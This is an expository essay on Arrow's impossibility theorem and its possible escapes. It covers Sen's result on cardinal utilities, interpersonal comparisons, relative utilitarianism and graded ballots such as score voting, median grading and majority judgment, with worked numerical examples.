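There is little direct evidence on whether voters' approval of a candidate depends on who else is running. According to *Who Else Is Running?* (2020), models of how people evaluate candidates generally assume that they consider each candidate's own political attributes. Researchers have learned a good deal this way about the effects of a candidate's race, gender and party, but the effect of the other candidates is a separate question. Surveys in which people both approved and rated candidates, such as those in Grenoble and Graz, can't answer it because each covered the candidates in a single election.

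The closest study to this question is a 2003 paper, cited by Horn, in which Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Yoriko Watanabe reported a systematic violation of IIA under approval voting. They connected it with contrast effects, in which an option looks better or worse because of what is next to it. In the five-voter example, a contrast effect could work in the same direction as Weber's rule by making B look more acceptable next to a terrible C, even to a voter who had never thought about averages or tactics.

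*Test of a Level of Aspiration Model of Group Decision Making* (Ohtsubo and Miller, 2008) reports two less direct experiments. Groups chose among three options, with C always the least preferred. The experiments tested a model that predicts that an irrelevant option can reverse a group's preference. A level of aspiration, roughly a standard for what is good enough, resembles the line an approval voter draws, but these were group decisions, not approval elections.

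The New York Sun's *'Attraction Effect' Helps Voters Pick From the Pack* describes an experiment by Lowenthal, a researcher at American University. One group of volunteers evaluated a candidate with a clean record, and another evaluated a candidate with a dubious reputation but a bolder economic plan. The clean candidate got the higher rating. A third group evaluated both candidates together and preferred the one with the bolder plan. The volunteers gave ratings, not approvals, and the experiment compared judging one candidate with judging two, so it doesn't show how many approvals would change if a third candidate entered. But it does make it harder to assume that people judge each candidate independently of the others.

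A better test would split voters into similar groups, give one group ballots with C and the other ballots without C at the same time, and compare how many approve A and B. It would also have to ask voters which of A and B they prefer, because C may change that too. Blin adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant plays safe and chooses steak over spaghetti. The diner then hears that lobster is also available, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen, and chooses spaghetti. If voters similarly learn something about A and B from C's candidacy, their preference between A and B may reverse, and IIA allows the result to change with it. An experiment that recorded only approvals couldn't distinguish this from the five-voter case, in which nobody's preference between A and B changes but B wins anyway.

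## Is cardinal information enough to escape the theorem?

Cardinal information isn't enough on its own. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when voters supply utility functions instead of rankings, if each voter's utilities have their own zero and unit. A rule can escape the theorem by comparing utilities between voters, and some of these comparisons don't require cardinal utilities.

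### Sen's framework

Sen replaced the social welfare function with a social welfare functional, F, which turns each profile of utility functions into one collective ranking. F must accept every profile of utility functions, have no dictator, and rank x above y if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every voter i, where uᵢ(x) is voter i's utility for candidate x. IIA becomes a condition on utilities, which we can call IIA for utilities. If no voter's utility for x or for y differs between two profiles, F must rank x and y the same way in both. Adding up utilities meets this condition but not Arrow's own IIA.

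We still have to say which features of the numbers are meaningful. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that Sen did this by listing the changes to utilities that don't affect the information they carry. F must return the same ranking after any such change. In Arrow's framework, we may change each voter's utilities in any way that preserves their order. If utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, we may change only the zero and unit of each voter's scale, replacing uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and both aᵢ and bᵢ can differ between voters.

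### Why Arrow's result returns

Suppose these separate changes of zero and unit don't affect F's output, and F also satisfies IIA for utilities. Take two profiles in which each voter has the same ranking of A and B in both, but different utilities for them.

| Utilities for A, B and C | First profile | Second profile | Second profile, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10, 4, 0 | 3, 1, 2 | 10, 4, 7 |
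| Voter 2 | 2, 8, 5 | 0, 1, 9 | 2, 8, 56 |

To get the last column, we multiply voter 1's utilities by 3 and add 1, and multiply voter 2's by 6 and add 2. This rescaling carries no information, so F ranks the candidates the same way before and after it. The rescaled utilities for A and B equal those in the first profile, so by IIA for utilities, F ranks A and B the same way in the rescaled profile as in the first. F therefore ranks A and B the same way in the first and second profiles.

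This works for any two profiles u and v that agree on how each voter ranks x and y. For a voter who isn't indifferent, let

aᵢ = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) and bᵢ = uᵢ(x) − aᵢvᵢ(x).

Since the voter has the same preference in both profiles, aᵢ is positive. For an indifferent voter, we can keep the unit and move only the zero point. The collective ranking of x and y then depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, which is Arrow's original IIA. This holds for every pair, so F uses only rankings, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

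The proof works because we can choose the zero and unit of a utility scale freely, which is enough to convert any two utilities into any other two in the same order. Comparing the sizes of gaps takes at least three candidates, but under IIA the ranking of two candidates can depend only on the utilities of those two. For example, a rule can't use the difference between utilities of 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 for A, B and C to rank A and B without using C's utility. Sen wrote that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", meaning that cardinal utilities don't seem to escape the theorem by themselves.

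### Approvals that depend on utilities

Sen's theorem also covers voters who approve every candidate above their average utility, as Weber advises. Changing the zero and unit of a voter's utility scale changes the average in the same way as the utilities, so the voter still approves the same candidates. Combining Weber's rule with approval counting therefore gives a social welfare functional that accepts every profile and is unaffected by separate changes to each voter's zero and unit. But it fails IIA for utilities, as in the five-voter race, where a change in C's utility alone changed the winner.

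Other strategies based only on relative utilities have the same problem. The rescaling argument doesn't use weak Pareto, so we can combine it with Wilson's theorem instead of Arrow's. If a procedure turns every profile of utilities into approval totals, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and ignores the zero and unit of each voter's utility scale, then it must fail IIA for utilities unless it always declares a complete tie. Voters can avoid this only by using a standard that depends on more than their relative utilities, such as a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates.

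### Cardinal preferences for the group

Sen's functional takes in utilities but returns only a ranking. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that an impossibility would remain even if the group's preferences were cardinal too. Schmeidler and Kalai proved this in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977), using a continuity axiom, which rules out sudden jumps.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) compares this theorem with Sen's. In Schmeidler and Kalai's version, the voters and the group have preferences over lotteries, which we can represent by utilities with an arbitrary zero and unit. IIA says that the group's preferences over lotteries among a given set of candidates depend only on the voters' preferences over those lotteries. When the set has three candidates, the voters' preferences include the relative sizes of their utility gaps, so the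 group may take these into account. A dictator is a voter whose cardinal preferences the group always copies in full, so the condition that there is no dictator is weaker than in Arrow's theorem. Even so, there is always a dictator when there are four or more candidates.

According to Brandl and Brandt, Hylland (1980) pointed out that the theorem doesn't need the continuity axiom, although Schmeidler and Kalai had said that the result fails without it. Hylland made the point in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, a comment on their paper.

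Lotteries raise a difficulty for Sen's theorem as well, because it assumes that voters may have any utility function. A voter who follows expected utility theory must value an even chance of A or B exactly halfway between A and B, which rules out many functions. Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that Sen's conclusion still holds under this restriction.

Brandl and Brandt also prove that if voters and the group compare lotteries by expected utility, a rule can satisfy IIA, a Pareto condition and anonymity only when voters have dichotomous preferences. That rule is approval voting. Voters with dichotomous preferences assign at most two levels of utility to the alternatives, so they have no relative gaps to report.

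### What comparability adds

IIA for utilities is much less restrictive if we can compare utilities between voters. According to Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2004), a functional that is defined for every profile satisfies both this condition and Pareto indifference exactly when its ranking of two candidates depends only on the voters' utilities for those two. We then have to rank lists of numbers. With two voters, we might have to rank (9, 1) for A against (6, 5) for B, with voter 1's utility listed first.

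One rule adds up the utilities. Another, maximin, ranks each candidate by the utility of the voter who would be worst off if that candidate won. The two rules rely on different comparisons, as we can see by changing the numbers.

| | A | B | Larger total | Better for the worst-off voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 9, 1 | 6, 5 | B, by 11 to 10 | B, by 5 to 1 |
| Add 10 to voter 2's utilities | 9, 11 | 6, 15 | B, by 21 to 20 | A, by 9 to 6 |
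| Square everyone's utilities | 81, 1 | 36, 25 | A, by 82 to 61 | B, by 25 to 1 |

Comparing two candidates by their total utility requires comparable differences, so that we can tell whether voter 1 gains more from A than voter 2 loses. All voters must therefore share a unit, but they needn't share a zero, because moving one voter's zero adds the same amount to both totals. Maximin requires comparable levels, so that we can tell who is worse off. Squaring everyone's nonnegative utilities preserves that information because it changes all the levels by the same rule and keeps them in order.

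Comparing utility levels between people requires only ordinal information. Maximin ignores the sizes of utility gaps, yet it meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on comparing people, with IIA for utilities replacing IIA. Cardinal utility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of escape.

The escape leaves few rules. Roberts reports that if only differences are comparable, the rules that satisfy the remaining conditions rank candidates by a weighted sum of utilities, a result Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977. Anonymity makes the weights equal. Other facts may decide the order of candidates with equal sums. If only levels are comparable, a candidate's standing depends on the utility of a single person, identified either by name or by position in the order from best off to worst off. Anonymity rules out identification by name, and a mild requirement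 not to favour the better off then leads to maximin. As a voting rule, maximin would give a single voter who loathed a candidate enormous influence.

Even a rule that can compare both levels and differences of utility between people is limited. Suppose it treats utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) for two people as equally good for society. Doubling all utilities and subtracting 10 preserves those comparisons, leaves (10, 10) the same and turns (8, 14) into (6, 18), so the rule must treat (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good too. Roberts observes that the rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, since it has no absolute scale on which to measure inequality.

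A meaningful zero allows further rules, even without a common unit. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) gives an example in which all utilities are positive and we may change only each voter's unit. We can multiply the voters' utilities for each candidate and rank candidates by the product. If voters 1 and 2 have utilities of 10 and 2 for A, and 4 and 6 for B, then B leads by 24 to 20. Doubling voter 1's utilities makes it 48 to 40, so B still leads. This rule satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and IIA for utilities. Sen's proof doesn't work here because it requires matching any two of a voter's utilities to any other two, and one adjustable number per voter isn't enough to do that.

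Baccelli also cites a 2001 result by Christian List, in which utilities are ordinal except for a "zero line" that has a fixed meaning. If voters approve exactly the candidates above this line, their approvals stay the same however we relabel utilities, as long as we preserve their order and the line. The approval totals then satisfy IIA for utilities with no cardinal information, although ties can still violate weak Pareto. It is hard to say what makes the line more than an arbitrary mark chosen by each voter.

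### Stretching every voter's scale from 0 to 1

Instead of asking whether voters have a common scale, we could give them one. For each voter, set the utility of the favourite candidate to 1 and that of the last choice to 0, and put the others in between in proportion:

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − voter i's lowest utility) / (voter i's highest utility − voter i's lowest utility).

Relative utilitarianism ranks candidates by the sum of these numbers. Any change to the zero or unit of a voter's utility scale cancels out of the formula. Relative utilitarianism fails only one of the conditions in Sen's theorem, IIA for utilities.

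Arrow attacked this proposal in his 1951 book, in a passage that Hillinger discusses in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005). In a restated version of his example, voters 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and voter 3 values them at 5, 10 and 0. The table shows the stretched utilities for Arrow's two cases and one added case.

| | Voters 1 and 2, each | Voter 3 | Total for A | Total for B |
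|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | A 0.5, B 1, C 0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Voters 1 and 2 now value C at 8 | A 1, B 0.5, C 0 | A 0.5, B 1, C 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C withdraws | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | 2 | 1 |

Arrow compared the first row with the last. Everybody ranks C last, yet B wins while C is running and A wins if C withdraws, which violates candidate-removal independence. The middle row shows that IIA for utilities also fails. Nobody's utility for A or B has changed, but C is now close behind B for voters 1 and 2, so stretching their scales makes the gap between A and B five times as large.

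Baccelli describes a weaker condition that relative utilitarianism does meet. It requires the ranking of x and y to stay the same if each voter's utilities for x and y, and the gap in utility between that voter's best and worst candidates, stay the same. This resembles Maskin's MIIA, which holds fixed the number of candidates between x and y. In the table, the gap for voters 1 and 2 shrinks from 10 to 2, so the weaker condition allows the leader to change.

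Another objection is to the stretching itself, which gives a voter who finds all the candidates nearly the same as large a range as one who thinks the election is a matter of life and death. If we can't compare how strongly different people feel, we can't say whether this is accurate or a distortion.

### Is all voting already cardinal?

Hillinger (2004), in *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice*, argues that every voting method adds up scores, so all are cardinal and Arrow's theorem applies to none of them. Plurality voting has scores of 1 and 0 but lets each voter give only one 1. The Borda count has more scores and makes voters use each exactly once. Approval voting uses the same scores as plurality but lets voters give a 1 to as many candidates as they like. Hillinger blames restrictions on how voters use scores for the familiar failures of voting methods, and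 favours a ballot with scores of −1, 0 and 1 that voters can use freely.

A voting rule can add up numbers without receiving any cardinal information from the voters. The Borda count turns each voter's ranking into points, and the equal spacing between the points comes from the rule. It is a social welfare function in Arrow's sense, and it fails IIA. Approval voting also supplies its own numbers, since it counts a mark as 1 and no mark as 0. A voter who marks A but not B hasn't told us how much better they think A is.

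Hillinger has a better reply to Arrow's three-voter example. The problem arose because Arrow rescaled the voters' utilities after C withdrew. If voters instead score each candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on who is running, their scores for A and B stay the same without C, and B still wins by 2.8 to 2.5. An approval voter could likewise approve everyone above the middle of the scale, whoever is running. This restores IIA for utilities. But Hillinger assumes here, as Arrow did, that voters are sincere, so they keep to the scale even when exaggerating would give them more influence. Without C, for example, voters 1 and 2 could elect A by lowering their scores for B to 0.

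We also need a reason to count one voter's 0.9 the same as another's. Hillinger argues that a common scale with fixed ends gives all voters the same power to influence the result. That is a good reason to add up the scores, even if they don't measure comparable amounts of welfare. But it doesn't show that the candidate with the highest total does people the most good, because using the same grades doesn't make voters' utilities comparable.

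Hillinger goes further and argues that nobody can avoid comparing utilities, because any decision that isn't unanimous has losers and so implies a judgment that the gains outweigh the losses. But a defender of majority voting can accept a result because everyone had an equal vote, without believing that the winners gained more than the losers lost.

In the same 2005 paper, Hillinger calls it odd that Samuelson expected an impossibility theorem for cardinal aggregation, but Schmeidler and Kalai had proved such a theorem in 1977.

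### Are comparisons necessary?

In the 1970s several theorists summed up Arrow's theorem by saying that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. Most specialists now reject this. The Borda count and relative utilitarianism have no dictator and don't assume that people's utilities are comparable, but they give up IIA. Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information about welfare the most promising escape from the theorem, while Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, whom Baccelli quotes, suggest that the most promising escape may be to abandon IIA.

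Baccelli accepts the counterexamples but thinks the old claim was nearly right. If one voter's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and another's are 10, 1 and 0, then B is nine-tenths of the way from the worst candidate to the best for the first voter and one-tenth for the second. We can compare these fractions without assuming that the voters share a utility scale, and relative utilitarianism does so. The Borda count also compares voters, by how many candidates each ranks below B, but not by how much welfare they have. On this view, giving up IIA is another way to allow comparisons between voters, as Arrow recognised.

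Baccelli's revised claim is that social choice requires comparing either people's welfare or other individual data. Fleurbaey and Hammond had already doubted that such a claim is informative, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that non-dictatorship already rules out comparing people merely by name, and that the remaining comparisons are what the different escapes from the theorem have in common. This seems to describe the rules correctly, and it fits approval voting, which compares voters' marks whether or not anyone thinks the marks measure welfare. Baccelli deliberately leaves aside the question of which comparisons are morally relevant.

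### A common unit from ordinary preferences

Arrow's later doubts about adding utilities were mainly about whether there was anything to add. "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add", he said of utilities in 1987. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote the remark and try to construct utilities that can be added, using only ordinal preferences.

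Their simplest case is a good that everyone values in the same steady way, so that t more units of it always raise each person's utility by t. The good then works as a measuring stick, and a utility difference of 3 means the value of three units for everybody. Caradonna and Raines extend this to "virtual commodities", which needn't be physical goods. A virtual commodity is a family of changes φₜ to the options, where making a change of size t and then one of size t′ has the same effect as making one of size t + t′. Utilities are comparable if there is a virtual commodity for which

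uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every option x and every feasible amount t.

They then prove an Arrow-style theorem about profiles that are comparable in this sense. Suppose a planner uses only comparisons of utility differences and satisfies IIA for utilities, anonymity and strong Pareto (if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, society is better off). The planner must then rank the options by the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers had assumed that utility differences are comparable, whereas here the common unit justifies comparing them.

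The unit doesn't show how strongly people feel, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim it does. The same preferences may fit several units, which can lead to different utilitarian rankings. For preferences over lotteries, one unit leads to adding ordinary expected utilities, another to relative utilitarianism, and another to a product rule named after John Nash. Choosing among the units takes a further economic or moral judgment.

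Some preferences have no common unit. More of the virtual commodity must make everyone better off, so a common unit requires some change that everyone would welcome. The theory also needs a continuous range of options, so to apply it to an election we have to consider lotteries among the candidates. Suppose Condorcet's three voters, who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, each have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Each candidate gives the three voters a total utility of 15, and so does every lottery. No change can benefit all three voters, so they have no common unit, and the theory gives no utilitarian ranking in the example Arrow began with.

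## Which rules fall outside the theorem, and in what sense?

Arrow's theorem is about functions of rankings, so it doesn't cover a rule whose result can change while every voter's ranking stays the same. Score voting is such a rule. Each voter gives each candidate a number, here from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Suppose one voter gives A 10 and B 0, and two others give A 5 and B 6. A wins by 20 to 12. If the first voter raises B from 0 to 9, B wins by 21 to 20. The first voter still ranks A above B, so no ranking has changed, and a rule that used only rankings would give the same result both times.

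Score voting therefore fails IIA, even with only two candidates. The result changed because one voter came to think much better of B, which seems relevant to whether B should win. Score voting does satisfy a version of IIA suited to scores, which holds fixed the grades that voters give A and B, not just their order.

### Arrow's conditions for graded ballots

Michael Morreau, who wrote the entry on Arrow's theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and revised it in December 2025, restates all the conditions for graded ballots. He starts from a list of grades in a fixed order, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, or the numbers from 10 down to 0. Voter i's ballot is a grade function Gᵢ, which assigns a grade Gᵢ(x) to every candidate x. A grade profile ⟨G₁, …, Gₙ⟩ has one grade function for each voter, and f turns each admissible grade profile into a collective ranking.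 The conditions become:

- Unrestricted domain: f accepts every list of grade functions.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter gives x a higher grade than y, then x comes above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter d such that x comes above y whenever d gives x a higher grade than y.
- IIA for grades: if Gᵢ(x) = Gᵢ*(x) and Gᵢ(y) = Gᵢ*(y) for every voter i, then f ranks x and y the same way in both profiles.

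Score voting meets all five conditions. Totals can't form a cycle, and each candidate's total depends only on that candidate's grades. If every voter scores A above B, A has the larger total. No voter is a dictator, since a voter who gives A 10 and B 9 is outvoted by one who gives A 0 and B 10. Approval voting is score voting with two grades, so it meets the conditions for the same reasons.

Supporters of score voting emphasize this. The web page *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* checks score voting against an informal version of Arrow's conditions and finds that it "accomplishes the impossible". It argues that a voter's score for C "in no way affects her scoring of A and B". That is true of how officials count the ballots, but it is an assumption about how voters score candidates. The voters who approved everyone above their average changed their marks for B when they changed their minds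 about C. The page's fine print is more careful, explaining that several wordings of IIA are equivalent for ranked ballots but not for other ballots, and that score voting passes some and fails others.

### Grades without numbers

A rule can meet the restated conditions without adding anything up. Median grading, for example, ranks candidates by their middle grade. If three voters grade a candidate excellent, acceptable and terrible, the candidate's median is acceptable.

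Ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. Suppose there are 2k + 1 voters, with k at least 1. Each candidate's median is a grade, and grades are ordered, so the ranking can't cycle. For weak Pareto, suppose every voter grades x above y. At least k + 1 voters give y its median grade or better, and they all grade x higher than that, so x's median is higher than y's. For non-dictatorship, let one voter grade A good and B poor, and let everyone else do the opposite. A's median is then poor and B's is good, so that voter isn't a dictator. IIA for grades holds because a candidate's median depends only on that candidate's grades. With an even number of voters, we also need a convention, such as taking the lower of the two middle grades.

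Like score voting, median grading fails Arrow's own IIA, as in this example:

| | A | B at first | B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| Voter 2 | acceptable | good | good |
| Voter 3 | terrible | poor | poor |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

Voter 1 prefers A to B throughout, and the other two voters prefer B to A. B leads at first, but A leads later because voter 1's opinion of B has dropped sharply.

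These grades contain no cardinal information, because nobody has said whether the step from poor to acceptable is as large as the step from acceptable to good. The median doesn't depend on the size of those steps, but the result under score voting does. In the opening example the voters used the scores 0, 5, 6 and 10, and A won by 20 to 12. If we replace 5 with 1 and 6 with 9 on every ballot, the grades stay in the same order, but B wins by 18 to 12. B has the higher median in both cases.

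Whether a rule escapes Arrow's theorem doesn't depend only on whether it is "cardinal" or "ordinal". Arrow restricted ballots to rankings to keep out cardinal utility, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the restriction also keeps out grades that carry only ordinal information. Sen proved that cardinal utilities don't avoid Arrow's result if we can't compare them between voters. Median grading does compare voters, because it treats voter 1's "good" and voter 2's "good" as the same grade. We may relabel the grades, provided we relabel everyone's in the same way.

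### Two grades or more than two

Approval voting passes the restated conditions, but it doesn't fall outside Arrow's theorem in the same way as score voting and median grading. With five grades, a voter can grade three candidates in 125 ways but rank them in only 13, counting ties, so many ballots with different grades give the same ranking. An approval ballot contains nothing that affects the result beyond a two-level ranking.

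Approval voting avoids the theorem only because no voter can submit a ranking with three levels. This is easy to miss in the restated version of unrestricted domain, which requires the voting rule to accept every list of grades rather than every list of rankings. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* (2016) uses a stricter condition, under which voters must be able to express every combination of rankings of some set of candidates. That takes at least as many grades as there are candidates in the set. With three candidates, median grading with three or more grades meets this condition, but approval voting, which has only two grades, doesn't.

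Using approval ballots doesn't by itself put a rule in this position. Median grading with two grades is the pass-or-fail rule that violated IIA for rankings when a voter went from approving both A and B to approving neither. IIA for grades allows the result to change in that case, because both grades changed. The theorem that rules with two-level results have a dictator assumes IIA for rankings, so it doesn't apply to this rule.

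### Majority judgment and a common language

The best-known voting method based on medians is majority judgment, developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. It ranks candidates by their median grade. If two candidates have the same median, we remove one grade equal to that median from each and compare the new medians, using the lower of the two middle grades when the number of grades is even. We repeat this until the medians differ. Suppose A's grades are excellent, excellent, good, poor and poor, and B's are good, good, good, acceptable and acceptable. Both medians are good. Once we remove one "good" from each, A's lower middle grade is poor and B's is acceptable, so B ranks higher. The comparison uses only the two candidates' grades, so IIA for grades still holds.

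Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, regard a ballot as a message that depends on the voter's preferences but doesn't state them. A wine judge can dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. On this view, Arrow went wrong by using one ranking for both the voter's preferences and the message.

For methods that give each candidate a final grade, independence can be defined to mean that a candidate's final grade depends only on the grades that candidate received. This can be combined with four other conditions: equal treatment of candidates, equal treatment of voters, unanimity (if everyone gives a candidate the same grade, that is the final grade) and monotonicity (higher grades from voters never lower the final grade, and if every voter's grade rises, so does the final grade). A method meets all five conditions if and only if it applies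 one suitable function to each candidate's list of grades. The average, the median and the lowest grade all qualify. No rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but many satisfy these five, so choosing among them requires further reasons.

Balinski and Laraki prefer medians mainly because they are hard to manipulate. In the opening example, A wins by 20 to 12 although two of the three voters prefer B. If one of those two changes A from 5 to 0 and B from 6 to 10, B wins by 16 to 15. Under median grading, the same exaggeration leaves A's median at 5 and B's at 6. A voter who has graded a candidate above the median can't raise it, but may be able to lower it by switching to a grade below it. Someone who grades both A and B highly can therefore still have a reason to downgrade B.

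A median rule can also choose a candidate over one that nearly every voter prefers. Suppose 50 voters grade A excellent and B good, another 50 grade A poor and B terrible, and one voter grades A acceptable and B good. B wins because its median grade is good, while A's is only acceptable, yet 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. This doesn't violate weak Pareto, which requires A to rank above B only if all the voters prefer A.

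Balinski and Laraki say that voters need a common language of grades for any of this to work. They read Arrow's theorem as showing that "without a common language, there can be no consistent collective decision". They also expect these grades to be absolute, meaning that they don't depend on who else is running. Morreau quotes an example from their 2010 book, which concerns the 2002 French presidential election. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat Lionel Jospin, but were delighted when he beat the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Balinski and Laraki think those voters would probably have graded Chirac acceptable or poor against either opponent. If so, their grades would depend less on the opponent than their satisfaction with the result did, and less than approvals do when voters follow Weber's rule.

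### When voters draw the lines in different places

People can share a list of words and still use them differently. Morreau describes two graders, Mr. Easy and Ms. Measly, who mark two tests out of 100 and then convert the marks to letters. Easy gives a B for as little as 60. Measly requires 85 for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65.

| | Mark from Easy | Mark from Measly | Letters | Average mark |
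|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63 | 88 | B, B | 75.5 |
| Jill | 89 | 64 | B, D | 76.5 |

Anyone who sees only the letters will think that Jack did better, although the graders' own marks favour Jill.

We imagine that each grader has a precise opinion of how good each candidate is, and that thresholds divide those opinions into grades. We also choose a method for combining the opinions directly, such as averaging them. Morreau calls a rule for grades sound if its ranking agrees with the one this method would give, for any opinions that fit the reported grades and what we know about the thresholds.

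If everybody's thresholds are known and identical, a sound rule can exist. In Morreau's example, two graders may award only A, C or F, and B and D are reserved for combining different grades. An A and a C make a B, an A and an F make a C, and a C and an F make a D. If the five grades cover equal bands of merit, the result is always the grade whose band contains the average of the two opinions. The rule also meets all the restated conditions, given that graders may use only A, C and F.

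At the other extreme, each voter may have any thresholds, independently of the other voters, and we know nothing about these thresholds. Morreau shows in the following steps that Arrow's problem then arises again.

1. Suppose a voter grades A excellent, B good and C terrible. Someone with exactly the same opinions but stricter thresholds might grade them acceptable, poor and terrible. Any opinions that put A above B above C fit both ballots if we choose the thresholds to suit. So two ballots with the same ranking fit exactly the same opinions, and we learn nothing from the grades except the ranking.
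2. A sound rule must give the same result for two profiles that fit the same opinions. It can therefore use only the rankings.
3. Suppose that our method for combining opinions compares x and y using only what voters think of x and y. If every voter orders x and y the same way in two grade profiles, we can find opinions that fit each profile and agree exactly about x and y. A sound rule must then rank x and y the same way in both profiles, which is Arrow's original IIA.
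4. If the rule also satisfies weak Pareto, always produces a ranking, and can receive every combination of rankings of at least three candidates, it has a dictator by Arrow's theorem.

So a rule that meets these conditions and has no dictator can't be sound. The proof assumes finitely many candidates and a scale of merit with no gaps, no top and no bottom. Morreau admits that such a scale is psychologically unrealistic but expects weaker assumptions to be enough.

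Median grading still satisfies the restated conditions when thresholds vary, because those conditions concern only the grades on the ballots. But its result is then no longer guaranteed to reflect the voters' opinions. In the table where voter 1 moves B from good to terrible, voter 1 could have the same opinions on both ballots and only be using the words differently. B would win under one usage and A under the other.

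As in Sen's theorem, the voters' input is reduced to bare rankings. In Sen's theorem this happens because we can't compare utilities. Here it happens because we don't know how people use words, which is easier to fix. Panels of experts bring their standards into line by discussing difficult cases, studying model examples and holding meetings, but this would be hard to do with an electorate. Balinski and Laraki expect debates and media coverage to give the public a good sense of what the grades mean. Morreau doubts it, because campaigns use the same vague language as the ballots. Survey researchers can correct answers afterwards for differences in how people use a scale, but election officials who corrected ballots this way would be tampering with them.

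Morreau leaves open the possibility that differences in harshness cancel out among large numbers of voters, if for every harsh voter there is a correspondingly lenient one. This is the most promising defence of grading in elections, but it requires a voter's harshness to be unrelated to whom the voter supports. If A's supporters grade B harshly and B's supporters grade A leniently, adding more voters of both kinds won't remove A's advantage.

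### Where approval voters draw the line

An approval voter chooses only one threshold, which most approval ballots don't define. Morreau's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it needs at least three grades to express every ranking of three candidates, but his point about information still holds. If we know nothing about the thresholds, we can infer from a ballot approving A and B but not C only that the voter thinks both A and B are better than C.

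An example with two voters shows that approval voting is unsound in these circumstances. Suppose voter 1 rates A, B and C at 90, 50 and 10 on some scale of merit, and voter 2 rates them at 40, 60 and 10. Each voter approves every candidate they rate above their own cutoff.

| Voter 1's line | Voter 2's line | Voter 1 approves | Voter 2 approves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | A, B | B | B wins by 2 to 1 |
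| 60 | 30 | A | A, B | A wins by 2 to 1 |
| 55 | 55 | A | B | A and B tie |

The voters' opinions are the same in every row. No method of combining them could put B above A and also A above B, so approval voting can't be sound by any standard if the approval lines can move. This argument is simpler than Morreau's and doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem.

If all voters use the same line and we know where it is, approval totals have a clear meaning, since they count the voters who think a candidate clears that line. We may still not want to elect the candidate who clears it most often. In the last row, for example, A and B tie, although A's average merit is 65 and B's is 55. An instruction such as "approve every candidate who would do the job competently" might bring voters' lines closer together, but it can't stop them from moving the line when they think that would help their favourite.

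### Seven rules compared

When we ask whether a rule falls outside the theorem, we need to separate whether the rankings on the ballots, with equal marks counted as ties, are enough to determine the result from whether the rule meets IIA for grades. In the table, normalised score voting is score voting in which officials stretch every ballot to the full scale from 0 to 10, as relative utilitarianism does with utilities. Equal cumulative voting divides one vote equally among the candidates a voter approves. In STAR ("score then automatic runoff"), the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and the winner is the finalist whom more voters scored above the other.

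| Rule | Ballot | Do the rankings on the ballots fix the result? | IIA for grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Approve or not | Yes | Holds |
| Score voting | A number for each candidate | No | Holds |
| Median grading | A grade for each candidate | No | Holds |
| Majority judgment | A grade for each candidate | No | Holds |
| Normalised score voting | A number for each candidate | No | Fails |
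| Equal cumulative voting | Approve or not | Yes | Fails |
| STAR | A number for each candidate | No | Fails |

The third column describes what voters write on their ballots. If voters have fuller rankings in mind than their ballots show, those rankings don't determine the result under approval voting either. In the nine-voter example, the same rankings could elect any of three candidates, depending on which candidates each voter approves.

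STAR fails IIA for grades because of its runoff. Adding a third candidate to the opening example shows this. Voter 1 gives A 10, C 1 and B 0, and the other two voters each give B 6, A 5 and C 4. The totals for A, B and C are 20, 12 and 9, so A and B are the finalists, and B wins because two of the three voters prefer B to A. If voter 1 raises C from 1 to 7, C's total rises to 15 and C replaces B in the runoff. All three voters prefer A to C, so A wins. The winner has changed from B to A, although no voter has changed their grade for A or B or their ranking of the three candidates.

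Normalised score voting fails IIA for grades for the same reason as relative utilitarianism if officials stretch the scores. If voters stretch their own scores before filling in their ballots, and officials only add them up, the method counts in the table as score voting, which meets IIA for grades. The same candidates win either way. IIA for grades tests only the count, so it does not cover any dependence on third candidates that arises before voters mark their ballots.

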